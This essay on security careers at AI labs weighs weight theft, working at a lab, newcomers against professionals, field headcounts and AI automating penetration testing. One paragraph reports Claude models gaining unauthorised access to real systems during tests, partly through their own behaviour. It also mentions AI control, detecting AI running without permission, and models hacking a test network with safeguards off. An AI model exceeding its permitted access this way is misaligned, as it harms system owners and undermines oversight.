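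This depends on the companies having similar models. If one is well ahead, protecting its weights is valuable even if all the others are easy to steal from, because a thief would get only a worse model. Karnofsky's 2023 argument that partial security could delay a state by months also needs adjusting, because when several companies have comparable models, the delay depends on whichever company is easiest to steal from.

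So an extra engineer whose only job is to protect one lab's weights from the strongest states is probably worth less than Karnofsky suggested in 2023, unless that lab has a large lead or other labs copy the defences. An engineer who guards against sabotage or fixes everyday weaknesses is worth more by comparison. Since much of the work overlaps, the same person could often do both. The revision therefore weakens Karnofsky's original argument for security careers more than it reduces their value.

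Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 support Karnofsky's concern about everyday security. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and the models' own behaviour in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

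### Whether to work at a lab at all

Some people who worry about AI think no one who shares their concern should help a leading lab in any role. Better security lets a lab keep more of its lead and reassure customers and governments, which may help it build dangerous systems sooner. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

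Karnofsky had defended working at a lab in the 2025 interview. He thinks many of the competitors in AI development do not want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may not care. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects they would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He therefore rejects the common picture of AI development as a race that everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to leave, in which joining a lab makes the problem worse.

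Karnofsky accepted that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from the labs, progress would slow a little, and that this would be good in itself. But he thought the overall effect would be bad, because a company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later impose, and tell the world what the newest models can do. He also said he has to live with the possibility that his own work will do more harm than good.

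Karnofsky's argument is about whether labs would slow down, and it doesn't fully cover security staff. If a security engineer resigns, the lab still has its models, and they may be easier to steal or tamper with until it finds a replacement. This gives the engineer a better reason to stay than someone who makes models more capable would have, but it assumes the lab would move at the same speed either way. If customers, regulators or the lab's own leaders would insist on slowing down without a credible security team, then by staying the engineer helps the lab keep going. Karnofsky gave no evidence on whether they would insist on this.

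The choice of lab and the kind of work also matter. Protecting against sabotage helps the public even at a lab it has little reason to trust, because a hidden backdoor could give someone worse control of the model. The case for protecting the weights at such a lab is weaker if a state can get a similar model elsewhere, since the main effect may then be to keep the lab's methods from commercial rivals.

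## Whether newcomers suit the work, and how the advice changed

In 2019 a commenter on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post doubted that choosing security as a career was a reliable way to become good at it. The commenter had done a little security work and coursework, had known many security people at college, and had once tried to hire a security officer. People in the field seemed to the commenter to think differently, in a way that was hard to describe. The commenter thought that deliberately becoming good at security might be much harder than doing the same in machine learning, especially for broad jobs. Someone might learn to secure web browsers and still struggle to apply that knowledge to biosecurity.

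The commenter therefore wanted to persuade people already well into security careers to worry about global catastrophic risks, while still encouraging some newcomers to try. Persuading them could also be difficult, because many of the security people the commenter knew thought effective altruists were wrong about such risks, even though a lot of them feared that surveillance could entrench a totalitarian state. The commenter drew all this from personal acquaintances and called the claims "bold, unsubstantiated".

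Zabel and Muehlhauser thought the difficulty was more ordinary. When a reader asked why they expected the training to be so challenging, they pointed mainly to its technical content, and less to the secrecy or the unusual mix of talents. The reader then asked whether the bar ruled out only people who had struggled with maths at school, or whether recruits needed some extremely rare ability. Their answer was closer to the first.

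Many people could clear that bar and become competent professionals, but the authors wanted broader experience for the jobs they had in mind. They recommended preparing in roles where people handle many kinds of problem, face very capable attackers and sometimes devise original solutions. Another commenter, who had run security at a start-up, also recommended experience of real attacks, practice at breaking into systems, and work with non-technical colleagues. Few junior jobs offer all of that. One reader's large employer had at least ten security teams, each apparently doing fairly specialised work, so a newcomer there could get excellent training, but only in one part of the job.

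Some people had doubted that there would be enough jobs to justify the training. Muehlhauser replied that suitable people were even scarcer than the jobs, and might not meet the need even if many of them trained. But he was counting only people who already worry about catastrophic risk. If labs can fill the same jobs from the rest of the profession, there may be no shortage.

### Why not hire ordinary professionals?

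A commenter on Bloomfield's career review raised this problem in January 2023. They thought the case for the career depended on whether someone who understands an organisation's cause can do much more good there. Otherwise, the organisation could hire ordinary professionals and tell them what it was most worried about.

Bloomfield, who posts on the forum as Jarrah, answered with two examples. In one, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to protect it from an attack that could stop it achieving its mission. The contractors worked on the kind of security policies that reassure business customers, and told staff to follow them so the company wouldn't lose a sale, although the company had clearly explained that sales were not why it wanted security. Bloomfield could see why the contractors had misunderstood, because many companies pretend to care more about a mission than money and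 few do.

The other example was a conversation with the head of security at a large technology company. Bloomfield described the harm to the world if powerful AI leaked, and the security chief recommended, among other things, that labs buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a language model to brainwash its citizens. The security chief first replied that nobody could sue the lab over that anyway, but then agreed. Bloomfield thought the security chief was unused to considering risks beyond the company's survival and success, and did not see the reply as callous.

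The contractors' mistake supports recruiting people who already share the concern, but the security chief understood the point in one conversation. An experienced engineer who works at a lab for years would have much longer to learn it than a contractor on a short job. Bloomfield accepted that other contractors might do better, and thought they could handle technical tasks that need little judgement about the mission, such as installing a security product. These are only two anecdotes, so they don't show how common the problem is.

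The commenter found the reply helpful but concluded that relatively few people needed to develop the skill. They suggested that a consultancy could advise organisations on managing contractors and help brief them. The commenter compared security to mental health, which matters a great deal for doing good but is no reason to tell many people to train as psychiatrists. In another reply, a reader suggested that such a consultancy start with one or two organisations before trying to serve ten. The reader also thought each organisation needed someone inside with the power to make security decisions and personal responsibility for the results. A consultancy could suit small nonprofits well, but it looks less suitable for a lab if Karnofsky was right that security has to become part of a company's habits over years.

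A software developer with more than six years in security objected to treating it as one profession, comparing asking how to get into information security to asking how to "get into working on computers". The developer thought effective altruist organisations mainly needed people to run existing defences rather than build new ones, and warned against spending years practising attacks to prepare for defence. The former start-up security head had said in 2019 that there was "no substitute" for learning to attack a system.

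Bloomfield and the developer also disagreed about cutting a lab's network off from the internet, a measure Karnofsky suggested for AI models later that year. A beginner would have had little basis for judging who was right. Bloomfield thought this was impractical because AI research needed too much outside data, and that staff would bypass the barrier with infected USB drives. The developer had used such a network in the Israeli military, which blocked USB drives and had its own procedure for transferring data.

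They did agree about whom the organisations most needed. The developer wanted more heads of security who could tell a chief executive how cheaply someone could steal the company's secrets, set rules that employees would tolerate, and hire others who understood security. Bloomfield replied that such people tend to be senior and that the industry is short of them, while effective altruists, whom the advice was reaching, tend to be "younger and early to mid-career".

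By May 2024 Bloomfield was worried that too many people would specialise in security. In *We need non cybersecurity people too*, Bloomfield wrote that people often asked how to retrain in security, now that the community was paying more attention to it. Bloomfield answered that an oversupply of specialists would not be ideal even for security. An organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technology staff, because good engineers build systems that are easier to protect. Bloomfield therefore thought that people already on track for careers in software or IT infrastructure did not need to switch. The requests suggest that the earlier advice had changed some people's plans, but they don't show whether the labs later hired them.

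### What a newcomer adds

How much a newcomer adds depends heavily on whether the job would otherwise stay empty, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an experienced professional with no special interest in AI risk does 100 units of useful work a year at a lab. A trained newcomer who cares about AI risk might do 110, by concentrating on the right threats, or only 80, through lack of experience. The table shows how much the newcomer adds over five years, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

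| If the newcomer had not taken the job | Newcomer does 110 a year | Newcomer does 80 a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| A professional would have filled it at once | +50 | −100 |
| It would have stayed empty for one year, then gone to a professional | +150 | 0 |
| It would have stayed empty for all five years | +550 | +400 |

Even the better newcomer adds only a tenth of what a professional would have done if the lab could have hired that professional at once, but the weaker newcomer is still very valuable if nobody else would have taken the job. The example leaves out what the professional does instead, which could also be useful, particularly at another lab.

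Newcomers may need several years of training before they are ready to work, so the hiring trouble that labs reported in 2023 was a reason to train beginners only if the shortage was going to last. A shortage of senior people could well last, because experience takes long to build, but newcomers can't relieve it until they become senior themselves.

### Chaver's count

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, roughly counted the people working on these problems. The post was published after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and no later than 14 February 2026, when it was already on Chaver's author page on the discussion site LessWrong. Chaver called the research "relatively shallow" and did not present it as the funder's official view.

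The count covers five problems:

- protecting models from theft and tampering
- controlling who can use them, to prevent misuse
- verifying how people use computing power
- getting work safely out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy
- catching AI systems that run without permission

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced this work with catastrophic risks in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time. Of these contributors, 30 to 40 worked on protecting weights and algorithms from theft, and only 1 to 5 worked on the problem of AI systems running without permission. Chaver estimated that 150 to 200 people were working on securing critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks, and so did not make that a priority.

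Chaver estimated these figures by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each worked on relevant projects, but warned that the list probably missed independent and unpublished work. The list probably also omits many of the labs' own security staff, since Anthropic's team alone had grown to a few dozen.

Chaver's survey result appears to fit Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 forecast of demand for more than 25 specialists, and plausibly more than 75, within ten years, but the two measure different things. Zabel and Muehlhauser were forecasting jobs for people with substantial security experience, in biosecurity as well as AI. Chaver counted people who had already contributed, many of them part-time, to problems that also draw on hardware engineers and policy researchers. Such a count leaves out unfilled jobs and may include volunteers whose work doesn't correspond to any job. The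 survey makes the early fear of hardly any jobs look too pessimistic, but it cannot show how many jobs were unfilled.

A field can also be small because few organisations are hiring. Chaver found that policy research groups were fairly well established, but few organisations outside the labs were turning their proposals into working technology. A newly trained engineer does not solve that problem unless they can also start an organisation, and Chaver listed founders among the people the field needed.

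Chaver thought the scarcest people included mid-career security engineers from AI labs, national security or companies that run very large data centres. The field also lacked people who knew the hardware and software behind AI systems in depth, and people who could write technical standards and win support for them. Chaver wanted to fund training in AI risk for security engineers, whereas in 2019 the hope had mostly been that people already worried about catastrophe would train in security.

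Chaver gave several arguments against entering the field and called them all reasonable. A truly superintelligent AI might evade any protection, in which case only alignment would help. Security might be too expensive, or it might fail because people can be talked into mistakes. Other parts of AI safety might be smaller and at least as important. Better security might also increase other dangers, by concentrating power or tempting a rival to strike first.

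The argument about superintelligence is weakest against the original case for security careers, because a lab has to protect its models from human thieves long before it builds a superintelligence. The possibility that another field is smaller matters most to beginners, who could train for that field instead and would abandon far fewer skills than an experienced security engineer would.

### The advice in 2026

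80,000 Hours made this difference between beginners and professionals central to its *AI security* review, which discusses events from April to June 2026. It now considers the work "a much better fit" for people with security experience, because most people would find it easier to learn what they need about AI than to build enough skill in security. The necessary knowledge of AI is mostly conceptual and people can learn it on the job, so 80,000 Hours advises experienced professionals to start applying at once, without retraining first.

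80,000 Hours also reversed part of the earlier argument about motivation. In 2019 and 2023, the worry was that security professionals did not understand AI risk. In its new review, 80,000 Hours adds that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little practical security experience, and sometimes don't notice when security specialists have already solved their problem. Early researchers in AI control, which aims to stop untrustworthy AI systems from causing harm, missed useful ideas from sandboxing, a long-established way of isolating software. 80,000 Hours still values a focus on catastrophic risks, but as one of several things that help.

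The routes for beginners are narrower than before. Bloomfield's review described starting with a degree or an IT help desk job, then spending several years with a good employer. 80,000 Hours now suggests quickly becoming expert in one subfield (such as one method of verifying hardware), joining a selective AI research fellowship, or working at a leading research group. It tells beginners to start as soon as they can because the area is "unusually time-sensitive".

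These routes lead mainly to research, and may not produce the generalist heads of security whom Bloomfield and the developer wanted. The review also warns that colleagues may have no security background, managers may give little direction, and what a person builds may go unused. An experienced engineer can cope with these conditions more easily than a beginner can. In 2023 Karnofsky had counted the many mentors in ordinary security as an advantage, but a beginner who goes straight into AI security has less access to them.

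80,000 Hours emphasizes government more in its review than Karnofsky does in his two career posts. It recommends the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and says government needs experts to help clarify policy on AI security.

The 2023 advice may still have been right when 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky gave it. Someone who began training that spring could now have more than three years of experience, and might be among the people 80,000 Hours wants to apply. A person starting today has less time before AI becomes extremely capable, if it keeps advancing this fast. The most useful evidence would be how many people followed the older advice and where they ended up, but the review does not include this. The review is also not independent of the sources it agrees with, since Bloomfield and Chaver both appear in its acknowledgements.

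### Whether AI will do the work instead

Anyone planning years of training also has to consider how much of the work AI will do by the time they finish. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

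The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would fare against the kind of alert team a lab employs. The results still show that AI can do much of the work of a penetration tester, who breaks into a client's systems to find weaknesses, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Beginners who practise mainly on hacking exercises are learning the part of the job that AI already does very well.

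Models still failed many of the harder challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

Defence may also be slower to automate. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an AI system try thousands of things without caring what breaks, but a defender has to keep the company running and persuade people to change how they work, which Bloomfield and Karnofsky had both described as a large part of the job. A lab that hands its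 defences to AI also needs people to check that the AI is trustworthy, one of the problems that Chaver found very few people working on.

So far, better AI seems to have increased demand for security staff. The Star's *One job that is growing in the AI era?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, cites data from the job site Glassdoor showing 11% more cybersecurity postings in the first quarter than a year earlier. Some recruiters were turning clients away, partly because they lacked qualified candidates. One, whose firm specialises in security, said requests for highly technical executives had risen five- to sevenfold since the previous autumn. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the December test, and this advice could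 increase demand further.

Most of this evidence comes from recruiters looking for senior people and is of little use for judging junior jobs. The Star also reports that even Brian Gaudenti, an engineer with more than ten years in security, struggled at first to find work after leaving a large technology company in November 2025. He added projects made with AI tools to his portfolio, and the following April an AI start-up hired him to build its security team.

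A beginner now faces a riskier choice than Gaudenti did. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models could break into a hardened one. Someone who starts a four-year degree now will be looking for a first security job around the end of 2030. If companies have by then given AI the routine checks and testing that junior staff learn from, beginners may have few ways to gain experience, even if there is plenty of work for experienced defenders.
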